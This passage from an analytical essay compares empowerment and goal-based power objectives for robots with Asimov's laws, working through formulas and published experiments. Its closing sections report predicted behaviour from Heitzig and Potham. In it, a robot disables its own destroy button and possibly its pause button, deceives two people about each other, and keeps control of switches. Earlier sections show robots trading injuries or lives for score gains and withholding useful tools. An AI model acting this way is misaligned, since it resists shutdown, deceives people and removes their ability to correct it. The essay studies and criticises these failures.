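The most useful questions would change one thing at a time. Participants could compare one lost hand with two, a ten-minute restraint with a ten-hour one, or two people who can do the same things when only one is in pain. The survey should also include people who live with these conditions, since they know how much of their difficulty comes from the pain itself and how much from what it stops them doing. If their measured loss of function alone ranked migraine above a lost arm, leaving out pain would matter much less in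 practice than one would expect from the formula.

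## A limit on action and a quantity to trade

A robot that ranked harms exactly as people do would still need to know whether it may inflict a small harm for the sake of a larger gain. A harm prohibition settles this by taking some actions off the list, whatever good they would do. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a limit a side constraint. If $G(a)$ is the good that an action $a$ does and $L(a)$ the harm, a robot under a prohibition solves

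$$\max_a G(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(a) = 0$$

whereas a robot that trades solves

$$\max_a \left[\,G(a) - w\,L(a)\,\right]$$

where $w$ is the price of harm. The first robot won't break an arm however much good would come of it. The second has a price for every arm, and raising $w$ only makes the arm more expensive.

When a robot maximises human empowerment, it treats empowerment as a quantity it can trade off rather than a limit on its actions. Salge and Polani knew this and thought it was an advantage.

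### A scratch against all the robots on Earth

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani consider whether a robot should scratch one person to save all the peaceful robots on Earth. They say the Three Laws, read strictly, require the robot to spare the person and lose the robots, because injury falls under the First Law and the survival of robots only under the Third. They think some harms must be small enough to make this the wrong choice, since losing the robots would throw people back into a robotic "Stone Age".

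Salge and Polani are right about the scratch, but the First Law supports both choices, not just the one they object to. Its inaction clause also forbids letting people come to harm, and they expect the rescued robots to prevent many worse injuries later.

The example also shows only that a limit on harm shouldn't be set at zero. A designer could allow scratches in an emergency and still forbid broken bones, much as the contact limits for industrial robots permit a light knock. Showing that a robot should also weigh broken bones against other outcomes takes a further argument.

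If losing all robots reduced the empowerment of each of eight billion people by a thousandth of a bit, the total loss would be 8 million bits. The example person's life is worth 10.64 bits, so a robot that added up everyone's empowerment would kill as many as 750,000 such people to save the robots. Some people would accept such a trade if the stakes were high enough, but hardly anyone would for a thousandth of a bit each.

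### The companion that saved itself first

The game companion made a smaller trade of this sort. Guckelsberger and colleagues had it choose the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities: the player's empowerment (weighted 0.5), the companion's own empowerment (0.2), and the companion's influence on what the player perceives (0.3).

In one scenario, two enemies attacked at once. One threatened the companion's life, and the other attacked the player, who had enough health to survive a hit. The companion first dodged its own attacker and let the player take the damage. It then killed the player's attacker before it could kill the player, and finally killed the enemy chasing it. When the researchers repeated the scenario with the player down to one health point, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

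Salge and Polani point out that this violates the order of the Three Laws but may well suit the player, who loses one health point and keeps a companion. They add that it depends on the companion correctly judging that the shot won't do serious damage. I would be much less comfortable with a robot that made this calculation about a real person's arm.

The trade also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the companion gives up one bit of the player's empowerment to keep more than two and a half bits of its own, other things being equal. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment and warned that they might not work in another game. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), used the same scheme to build opponents that act to lower the player's empowerment, so changing the sign of one weight turns a bodyguard into an attacker. A separate limit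 on shooting the player would still hold if someone got that sign wrong, and Guckelsberger and colleagues mention that game designers could forbid certain actions in addition to using the score.

### Why a strict ranking doesn't help

Guckelsberger and colleagues also considered putting the player's empowerment strictly first and using the other two quantities only to break ties. As with the three quantities proposed for robots, exact ties are too rare for the lower-ranked quantities to have any influence.

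Asimov's ranking avoids this problem because his First Law is a limit. If a robot can sweep a floor in ten ways and none of them hurts anyone, all ten pass the First Law, and the robot can choose among them based on its orders and its own safety. If human empowerment replaces the First Law, each way gets a slightly different score, and the robot must take the highest-scoring one, even if its owner asked for another.

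### Preserving instead of maximising

Salge and Polani describe the robot's aim as "maximizing, or at least preserving" human empowerment. They expect both to have similar effects, but preserving can work as a limit. The robot may take any action that keeps the person's empowerment at or above some baseline $b$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(a) \geq b$$

All actions that meet this condition rank equally, so the robot can again use orders and self-preservation to choose among them. It also no longer has to rearrange the furniture to increase human empowerment by a thousandth of a bit.

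The difficulty is choosing $b$. It could be the empowerment the person has now, the empowerment they would have if the robot did nothing, or a fixed floor for everyone, such as one bit. With a three-step horizon, these give very different rules:

| What the robot does | Baseline: present level | Baseline: robot does nothing | Baseline: floor of one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the example person in one cell | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
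| Leaves someone in a cell it found locked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lets someone fall asleep | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Lets someone bleed to death | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

No column is acceptable as it stands. A robot that preserves the present level of empowerment would keep people awake, because someone asleep for the whole horizon has zero bits, though a horizon longer than a night would fix this. A robot that judges its actions against doing nothing never has to help anyone, so it satisfies the injury clause of the First Law but not the inaction clause. The one-bit floor protects lives but lets the robot take away nearly everything else.

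A limit also needs some tolerance, since almost any action carries a slight risk. If the robot may lower the score by up to 0.1 bits with each action and resets the baseline before each one, it can remove all of the example person's 10.64 bits in 107 actions. A baseline fixed for the day would prevent this.

Even with a fixed baseline, a gain in one of a person's abilities can offset the loss of another. Suppose the robot removes the example person's left hand and gives them a device with 16 settings, which the right hand can operate without losing any of its own settings. The person now has 25 × 8 × 16 = 3,200 outcomes, or 11.64 bits, which is one bit more than before. The limit on total empowerment therefore permits the amputation. To forbid it, the designer would need a separate limit for the hand, which brings back the list of protected abilities that a single score was supposed to replace.

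### Harm compared with a default action

Researchers who define harm formally also have to choose a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. Leaving out the surrounding circumstances, the harm done by an action $a$ that led to an outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

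where $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ an outcome it might have had, and $U$ how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum with zero means that only the cases in which the person would have been better off count as harm. The cases in which they would have been worse off count separately, as benefit.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

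If the patient is the example person and bits stand in for $U$, the figures are as follows:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected empowerment | 5.3 bits | 8.5 bits | 8.5 bits |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 3.2 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 1.1 bits |

A robot that maximises human empowerment is indifferent between the treatments, because benefit minus harm is 3.2 bits for both. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will lead to needless harm after some change in the environment. To avoid such harm, the agent needs to account for what would have happened otherwise.

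Their remedy is to subtract $\lambda h$ from the person's utility, where $\lambda$ is the robot's aversion to harm. Any $\lambda$ above zero makes the robot choose treatment 1. As $\lambda$ grows, the robot behaves more and more as if harm were forbidden, but for any finite $\lambda$ a large enough benefit still outweighs the harm.

A heavy penalty on harm can leave most of an action's benefit intact. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from clinical trials. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. By choosing a lower dose, a doctor could avoid 90% of the expected harm and lose only 2% of the drug's effect.

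### Harm compared with a default level

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below the default level and causes this outcome instead of a better one.

They criticise default actions with an example in which a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did that, so by the formula there is no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient has a different default in mind, namely no treatment.

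Both teams also deal with harms that would have happened anyway. If a factory press is about to crush the example person's hand and a robot crushes it a moment earlier, the person ends up with 7.64 bits whether or not the robot acts, so a simple comparison with doing nothing shows no loss. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the press never touched the hand, in which case the robot's action counts as causing the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by ignoring the robot's effect on the press. A robot that maximises empowerment makes neither adjustment, so it has no reason to avoid crushing a hand that would be crushed anyway. That may be tolerable in this case, but it would be dangerous in a robot that forecasts poorly.

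Another example from Beckers and colleagues shows how much depends on which actions the model includes. A self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures him much less than a collision would have. Under the definition, the car harmed Bob, but its maker can say that the only alternative was worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. Adding an alert to the model as a third action makes his complaint valid, provided he is right that he could have swerved. Beckers and colleagues claim only to show exactly what the dispute is about, not to settle it.

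### Injuring someone and failing to help

The baseline also separates harming someone from failing to help them. Richens and colleagues describe a patient who dies because nobody treats them. For a doctor with a duty to treat the patient, the default action is treatment, so a doctor who does nothing has harmed the patient. A bystander has no such duty and the default is to do nothing, so the bystander has failed to benefit the patient, which may still be morally wrong. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

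A maximised score can't draw this distinction, because subtracting the same baseline from every action's score leaves the best action unchanged:

$$\arg\max_a \left[\,\mathfrak{E}(a) - b\,\right] = \arg\max_a \mathfrak{E}(a)$$

If a robot breaks the example person's hand or fails to bring them a remote control with eight settings, they have 3 bits fewer than they could have had. The robot therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad. This becomes dangerous with two people, because a remote control with nine settings adds 3.17 bits. A robot that maximises the sum would break one person's hand if that were the only way to bring the other person that remote control.

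One benefit of the merger is that a maximising robot lifts a shelf off a trapped person whether it pushed the shelf over or found it there, and the person needs help in both cases. Asimov added the inaction clause to get this behaviour. But his clause only requires a robot to prevent harm, whereas a robot that maximises a score must also make every possible improvement and is allowed to injure people to do so.

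### An assistant that serves one person

The experiments of Yang and colleagues illustrate these choices. An assistant that maximised one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities the assistant might have, and trained assistants by trial and error for 1.25 million time steps per layout.

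The assistant's objective did not include the bystander, so any gain for the user justified any loss for the bystander. In one layout, the assistant took boxes from the sides of the grid, built a narrow passage with them and stood in it until the user came that way.

"Reduced" here means reduced relative to a baseline. Yang and colleagues define the bystander's loss as

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{trained})$$

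where $J_B$ adds up the bystander's empowerment over a run of 50 steps, counting later steps slightly less. The reference is the randomly acting assistant. This matters for the bystander who started out trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant will sometimes move the box, so the trained assistant that left it there caused a loss, which Yang and colleagues call disempowerment by omission. Compared with an assistant that did nothing at all, it would have caused no loss by leaving the box in place.

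A random assistant is an odd baseline for a real home, where moving furniture at random would be a nuisance. The rates might be quite different if the comparison were with an idle assistant. The layout generator also put boxes around the user's starting position, so the assistant usually had something to fix, and the rates may not carry over to ordinary rooms.

The experiments also estimated a person's empowerment with a quantity smaller than channel capacity. The program tried each first move equally often, let everyone move at random for the remaining two steps, and measured how much the first move still affected the person's position. On the example person's open floor, this gives 0.71 bits instead of 4.64. The estimate can rank situations, but it leaves out most of what someone could do with three deliberate steps.

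Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective made the assistant trade the user's goals against the bystander's instead of neglecting the bystander. The user reached fewer goals, and the bystander reached significantly more. Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. With a limit, the question would instead be how far the assistant may reduce the bystander's freedom, if at all.

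### Two bits against 4.64

The hardest case for a sum arises when one person has far fewer options than another. Consider a paralysed person who can only choose among four settings of a switch, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Their ventilator has come unplugged. In the next room, a robot is holding a door open for the example person. If it lets go, the door will lock and confine the example person to one cell for three steps, at a cost of 4.64 bits. The robot can do only one of two things:

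| The robot's choice | Example person | Paralysed person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps holding the door | 10.64 bits | 0 bits | 10.64 bits |
| Plugs in the ventilator | 6.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 8.00 bits |

A robot that maximises total bits holds the door and lets the paralysed person die. It would do the same if two such people depended on the ventilator, since saving both would bring the total to only 10 bits. The robot's forecast and its models of the people are accurate, so better engineering wouldn't change the result.

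Over a longer horizon of 100 steps, the three steps of confinement in the door example reduce empowerment by only 0.09 bits, so the robot saves the life. But it would still let the paralysed person die to save the example person's hand, because the hand is worth 3 bits at any horizon. Adding up the scores over time doesn't help either, since the hand is then worth 3 bits at every step and the paralysed person's life is worth 2.

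Small losses to many people can also outweigh the paralysed person's life. Losing access to one of 25 floor cells reduces a person's empowerment by 0.059 bits, so the robot would let the paralysed person die to spare 34 people that inconvenience. This case supports Beckers and colleagues' doubt that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probability, is always appropriate.

Measuring each loss as a share of the person's own score would save the paralysed person here, because death is a 100% loss and the confinement is a 44% loss. But three confined people would lose 131% in total, so the robot would again hold the door. A formula that gives more weight to people with little power would make such results rarer, but it would still add up gains and losses.

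A limit can do worse than the sum if it has the wrong baseline. If the baseline is continuing to hold the door, the example person loses 4.64 bits when the robot leaves it, while the paralysed person's death counts as no loss. The limit therefore forbids the rescue. The one-bit floor gives the right answer, because the example person keeps 6 bits in the cell and the paralysed person would otherwise fall to zero.

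The floor fails for a patient who is awake but completely paralysed. This patient already scores zero, so no floor above zero can give the robot a reason to save them. The First Law protects this patient because it applies to every human being, however few options they have.

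## Measuring power over goals instead of channel capacity

A robot that adds up bits lets the paralysed person die because it counts only outcomes, ignoring who has few of them and whether people can bring about the one they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that takes both into account. This measure, goal-based power, is roughly the number of possible goals a person could attain, adjusted for how reliably they could attain each one. The paper's August 2026 revision derives most of the formulas from axioms.

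The robot considers every goal a person might have instead of trying to find out which one they have, because preferences change and different preferences can explain the same behaviour.

### From one goal to everyone's power

A goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is at the window. For each goal, the robot calculates how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it, and discounts for delay:

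$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a number slightly below 1. If the process ends before the person reaches the goal, $C$ is 0. The forecast includes the person's likely mistakes and the robot's future behaviour.

The second step combines the goals into one number for each person $h$:

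$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in all, can reach each of four goals with 50% probability. With $\zeta = 2$, this gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues summarise the axioms behind this formula: goals count regardless of their labels, unreachable goals add nothing, reaching a goal reliably counts for more than reaching it uncertainly, and power over independent situations adds up.

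The third step combines people:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Heitzig and Potham set the inequality parameter $\xi$ to 1. Someone who can reliably attain $N$ goals then contributes $1/N$ to a sum that the robot tries to keep small. A person with 1,600 goals contributes almost nothing, and a person with one contributes 1, so the robot lowers the sum most by helping those with the fewest options. Given a few technical conditions, this is the only formula that satisfies the axioms. They require that everyone counts alike, that more power for anyone improves the score, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one also improves it, and that adding someone with unlimited power doesn't change it.

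The robot's reward at each moment is $-2^{-\eta P}$, where $\eta$ is slightly above 1 to discourage temporary drops in power. The robot adds up these rewards over time, giving later ones less weight. It chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one, because Heitzig and Potham expect any measure of power to miss something important that full maximisation could push to an extreme.

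### How far it agrees with channel capacity

The example person's goal-based power is $\log_2 1{,}600 = 10.64$ bits, the same as their channel capacity, if each of the 1,600 outcomes is a goal, the person makes no mistakes, and delay doesn't matter. The two measures differ when there is noise. For a single choice by a perfectly rational person, with each outcome as a goal and $\zeta = 1$, Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-based power is at least as large as channel capacity. The wheelchair that goes the wrong way 11% of the time has a channel capacity of half a bit but a goal-based power of $\log_2(0.89 + 0.89) = 0.83$ bits. With $\zeta = 2$, its goal-based power is 0.66 bits.

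Goal-based power also depends on whether the person gets the result they intended. Suppose the chair goes the wrong way nine times out of ten. Its channel capacity is 0.53 bits, whether or not the user has noticed. A user who still presses left to go left attains each goal only 10% of the time, so their goal-based power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.1^2) = -5.64$ bits. Once they learn to press the other button, it rises to 0.70 bits. A robot that raises goal-based power therefore has a reason to fix the wiring or explain it to the user.

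Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation, which is how much an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

$$\text{floor from goal-based power} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}$$

where empowerment is their version, which counts the whole path. The floor rises with goal-based power and comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links success rates to information. For the first wheelchair, Fano's inequality turns an 89% success rate into half a bit, exactly the chair's capacity. High goal-based power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that the person can attain any goal. A robot could rewire every switch so that each goal led to the wrong result, and goal revelation wouldn't change.

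In simulations of random one-step environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues excluded extreme cases from these environments, so the disagreement isn't confined to contrived examples.

### Injury and restraint

For many injuries, the new measure gives the same figures as channel capacity. If every outcome counts as a goal, losing a hand still lowers the example person's score by 3 bits. But the designer can now leave out abilities that matter to nobody. If no goal involves toes, being able to wiggle them in 16 ways adds nothing to the score, whereas it adds 4 bits to channel capacity.

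Hands would also be worthless under this measure if the goals left them out, so the list of goals raises the same problem as the list of senses. Ji and colleagues made a similar choice themselves when they restricted empowerment in a building task to the positions of three cubes. Heitzig and Potham hope to take the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. That seems more promising than relying on a designer's memory, since people write a lot about what they want to do with their hands.

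Measuring power over goals also captures restraint through false beliefs, which channel capacity misses. Heitzig and Potham's version for people with incomplete information predicts behaviour from what the person has observed. If a robot falsely tells someone that a door is locked, and they believe it and never try the door, they can't achieve their goals outside. The lie therefore reduces their measured power as much as locking the door would.

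Brief confinement costs something however far the robot looks ahead, because it delays the person's goals. A delay of $d$ steps to every goal reduces power by

$$\zeta\, d \log_2 \frac{1}{\gamma_h}$$

bits. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, ten steps cost 0.29 bits, about the same as in the 100-step capacity calculation. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$ they cost 3.04 bits, slightly more than a hand. The designer still has to choose how much a short confinement matters, now through the discount rate. But the robot can no longer count on a release that it keeps postponing, because the forecast uses what the robot will actually do.

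A worse problem comes from modelling mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's standard model, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is how well the action serves the goal and $\beta$ measures rationality. They suggest values of $\beta$ between 3 and 7, which correspond to error rates of roughly 5% and 0.1% in a choice between two options. With $k$ options that each attain a different goal, the person picks the right one with probability

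$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

so too many options can reduce their power. The best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or 19 when $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. Heitzig and Potham present this as an advantage, because the robot won't overwhelm people with choices. But suppose the robot models the example person as choosing among all 1,600 outcomes at once:

| Rationality of the person | Free, 1,600 outcomes | Shut in one cell, 64 outcomes |
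|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.64 bits | 6.00 bits |
| $\beta = 7$ | 8.05 bits | 5.84 bits |
| $\beta = 3$ | −2.02 bits | 1.90 bits |

In the last row, locking the person up increases their measured power. This is a flaw in the model, which assumes the person will miss the door 99 times out of 100 because the room has many other places to stand. Real people don't behave that way, and a better model would break the choice into smaller ones. But a robot that underestimates someone's competence could easily find reasons to restrict them, and the people most at risk would be those whom others already underestimate.

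### Dangerous things and human mistakes

Goal-based power accounts for people's likely mistakes, so it can give a robot a reason to withhold something a person might misuse. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to provide dangerous means only if it believes the person is sufficiently rational and most probably won't harm themselves. They argue for this prediction but don't prove it in general.

They support it with an example about a pill that puts someone into a permanent coma. A person who is awake can attain the equivalent of $x$ goals. In a coma they can attain only one, staying alive, so they have 0 bits. The pill adds an option worth $v$, a number between 0 and 1, and at each step the person takes it with probability $p$. If $x$ is large, the robot provides the pill only when

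$$p \lesssim \frac{1-\gamma_r}{\gamma_r}\cdot\frac{v}{x^2}$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor for future power. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $x = 100$, the chance must be below about $v$ in a million per step. For the example person's 1,600 goals, it must be below about $v$ in 250 million.

Refusing to hand out coma pills is easy to defend, but the same formula also applies to useful tools such as kitchen knives. Even if a tool gave the example person unlimited new options, the robot would withhold it if the chance of fatal misuse exceeded about six in a million per step. Someone with 1,600 goals contributes only 1/1,600 to the sum, so more options can hardly improve the score, while death raises their contribution to 1.

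The formula that protects the least powerful people therefore also makes the robot very cautious about risks to any one person. The next table compares it with maximising bits over three steps. For simplicity, the goal-based robot considers only the next state, with $\eta = 1$:

| Choice for the example person | Maximising bits | Goal-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Confines them to one cell to avert a risk of death above | 44% | 1.5% |
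| Exposes them to a risk of death to save a hand, up to | 28% | 0.4% |

The disability weights implied a risk limit of about 12% for an untreated lost arm. By that standard, the bit-maximising robot accepts too much risk and the goal-based robot accepts too little. Salge worried about robots that protect people oppressively, and a robot with the goal-based reward might do so even if it doesn't look far ahead.

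A robot can guard against mistaken orders by asking for confirmation, which is gentler than refusing. Suppose someone wants either A or B but gives or confirms the wrong order one time in ten. If the robot obeys at once, they get what they wanted 90% of the time. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, they get it 98.8% of the time. Further questions add delay, so the best number of confirmations depends on how Heitzig and Potham discount delay. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, it is two under their 2025 formula and one under the revised formula.

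The robot eventually obeys, because an order it never carried out would give the person no choice. If someone ordered it to throw their only spare key into a lake, it would probably ask whether they were sure and then throw it. This robot follows the Second Law more closely than one that weighs only channel capacity, though someone determined to harm themselves could also confirm an order.

### The paralysed person again

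The aggregate changes the choice between holding the door and plugging in the ventilator. Treat each person's outcomes as reliable goals and set $\xi = 1$:

| What happens | Paralysed person | Example person | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loses anything | 2.00 bits | 10.64 bits | 2.00 |
| The example person is shut in | 2.00 bits | 6.00 bits | 1.91 |
| The paralysed person dies | 0 bits | 10.64 bits | 0.00 |
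| The example person dies | 2.00 bits | 0 bits | −0.32 |

The robot lets go of the door and plugs in the ventilator, because an aggregate of 1.91 is much better than 0.00. This is an improvement, and the designer doesn't have to treat ventilators as a special case.

But the last two rows show that a bias remains. If an accident threatens both people and the robot can save only one, it saves the example person, because 0.00 is better than −0.32. The dead person contributes 1 to the sum either way, so the decision depends on how much power the survivor has. For the same reason, a two-handed person still takes priority over a one-handed one, a distinction the First Law doesn't make.

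Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ because it protects a person's last binary choice. Taking someone from 1 bit to 0 raises their contribution from 1/2 to 1. Anyone else with at least 1 bit contributes at most 1/2, so no gain for one other person can make up for the loss. An assistant like those Yang and colleagues tested, with one user and one bystander, would have no reason to freeze the bystander permanently if both started with at least 1 bit.

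The protection is weaker when there are more people. The general theorem says that gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit each can't make up for the loss if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

With $\xi = 1$, this covers one other person. The robot would take away a third person's last bit if that let it raise two people from 1 bit to 3 bits. It would also let the paralysed person die to keep more than 50 people like the one in the example from being shut in for three steps. Summing bits justified killing as many as 750,000 people to save all the world's robots. The new aggregate lowers that number to about 3,500.

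Protecting the last bit against gains to eight billion people would require $\xi \approx 33$. The robot would then cut the example person's power from 10.64 bits to about 2.1 bits to spare the paralysed person a loss of 0.01 bits.

The theorem also doesn't protect anything above the last bit. If the robot removes both of the example person's hands, 25 outcomes remain, and the person's contribution to the sum rises by about 0.04, from 1/1,600 to 1/25. Giving the paralysed person a fifth switch setting lowers their contribution by 0.05, from 1/4 to 1/5. The robot would therefore cut off the first person's hands if that were the only way to give the paralysed person the extra setting. Forbidding any fall in the aggregate wouldn't prevent this, because the aggregate rises.

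Someone who is awake but completely paralysed does even worse. Suppose hospital staff move this patient among four rooms at random, and being in each room is a goal. With $\zeta = 2$, the patient has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25^2) = -2$ bits. If death leaves only one certain outcome, it gives 0 bits, so the robot counts death as an improvement. Channel capacity is zero in both cases, so that measure at least doesn't favour death. A realistic chance of recovery could change the robot's decision, but a patient without one would be in danger.

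### Pain as one goal among others

Measuring power over goals doesn't make constant pain lower the score. Being at the window without pain can be a goal, and agony makes it unattainable, but the neutrality axiom treats all goals alike, so being at the window in agony also counts as a goal. The example person can attain 1,600 painless goals in comfort and 1,600 painful ones in agony, so both situations score 10.64 bits. A wound that the person can make hurt at will still adds 1 bit, because the person can then attain both the painless and the painful goals.

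The designer could get a different answer by grouping the goals differently. Every state must belong to some goal, but the goals need not be equally specific. If "being in pain" were a single goal and the 1,600 painless outcomes were separate ones, a person in constant agony would have only one attainable goal, and so 0 bits of power over goals. The robot would then rate agony as badly as death, solely because of how the designer grouped the goals.

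Heitzig and Potham mention a more principled option, which is to give more plausible goals a greater weight $w(g)$:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g w(g)\,C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If painless goals have a weight of 1 and painful ones a weight of one half, constant agony lowers the example person's score by 1 bit. Agony ranks as worse than losing a hand only if the weight of painful goals is below one eighth. At one hundredth, agony lowers the score by 6.64 bits. The wound now adds almost nothing to the score, and relieving constant pain improves it.

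This repair loses some of the measure's appeal, because somebody has to learn what people want. The revised proposal allows the robot to learn the weights from people and describes the result as a middle ground between empowering them and assisting with their actual goals. The robot doesn't need to know much to account for pain, since it can learn that people rarely want to be in agony even if it doesn't know whether they prefer the window or the door. Harder cases would include a marathon runner, or a patient who refuses a painkiller to stay alert for a visitor.

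The robot might also manipulate learned weights. If it could persuade people to want what they can already get, their measured power would rise without any change in their circumstances. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a companion manuscript studies how this kind of objective can be gamed through its list of goals.

### A key, a door and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure on a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and a green square they wanted to reach, and the person couldn't open the door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go and treated every open cell as a possible goal.

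In training, the program first learned how a person would pursue each goal, and the robot then learned by trial and error which actions increased the person's power. The settings were $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 1.1$. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

Moving aside is the most interesting part, because a robot that stopped in the doorway would have blocked the person's way even with the door open. However, a robot that maximised channel capacity would have had much the same reason to do all of this, and the experiment didn't include one for comparison. Nothing on the grid could injure anyone, and with only one person, the experiment couldn't show how the aggregate divides power among people.

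Heitzig and Potham also predict less welcome behaviour. In one example, a robot opens boxes of switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches people can't use would delay the next box. It ends up with more power than the person it is helping, although it never sought power for itself.

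The robot may also deceive people about each other. Suppose two people each have one goal and can cooperate or not. If both cooperate, each succeeds 75% of the time. If only one does, that person succeeds a third of the time and the other always succeeds. If neither does, each succeeds a sixth of the time. Someone who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so a robot can get both to cooperate, and improve the aggregate, by falsely convincing each that the other will refuse. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about what others will do.

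Their robot would usually let people pause it but not destroy it. In a worked example, a person has a pause button and a destroy button, and can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help. The robot expects a 1% chance of the person pressing each button at each opportunity. It leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, unless the person would have almost no power without the robot. If the chance of the destroy button being pressed falls to 0.1%, the robot enables that button only when the person could still attain at least 92 goals alone. A robot that considers itself very useful might disable the pause button as well.

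Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's aggregate power. That defence is weak if the robot's model of humans is wrong, because that is when people would most need the destroy button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start reducing people's power, which should give it a reason to leave the button working.
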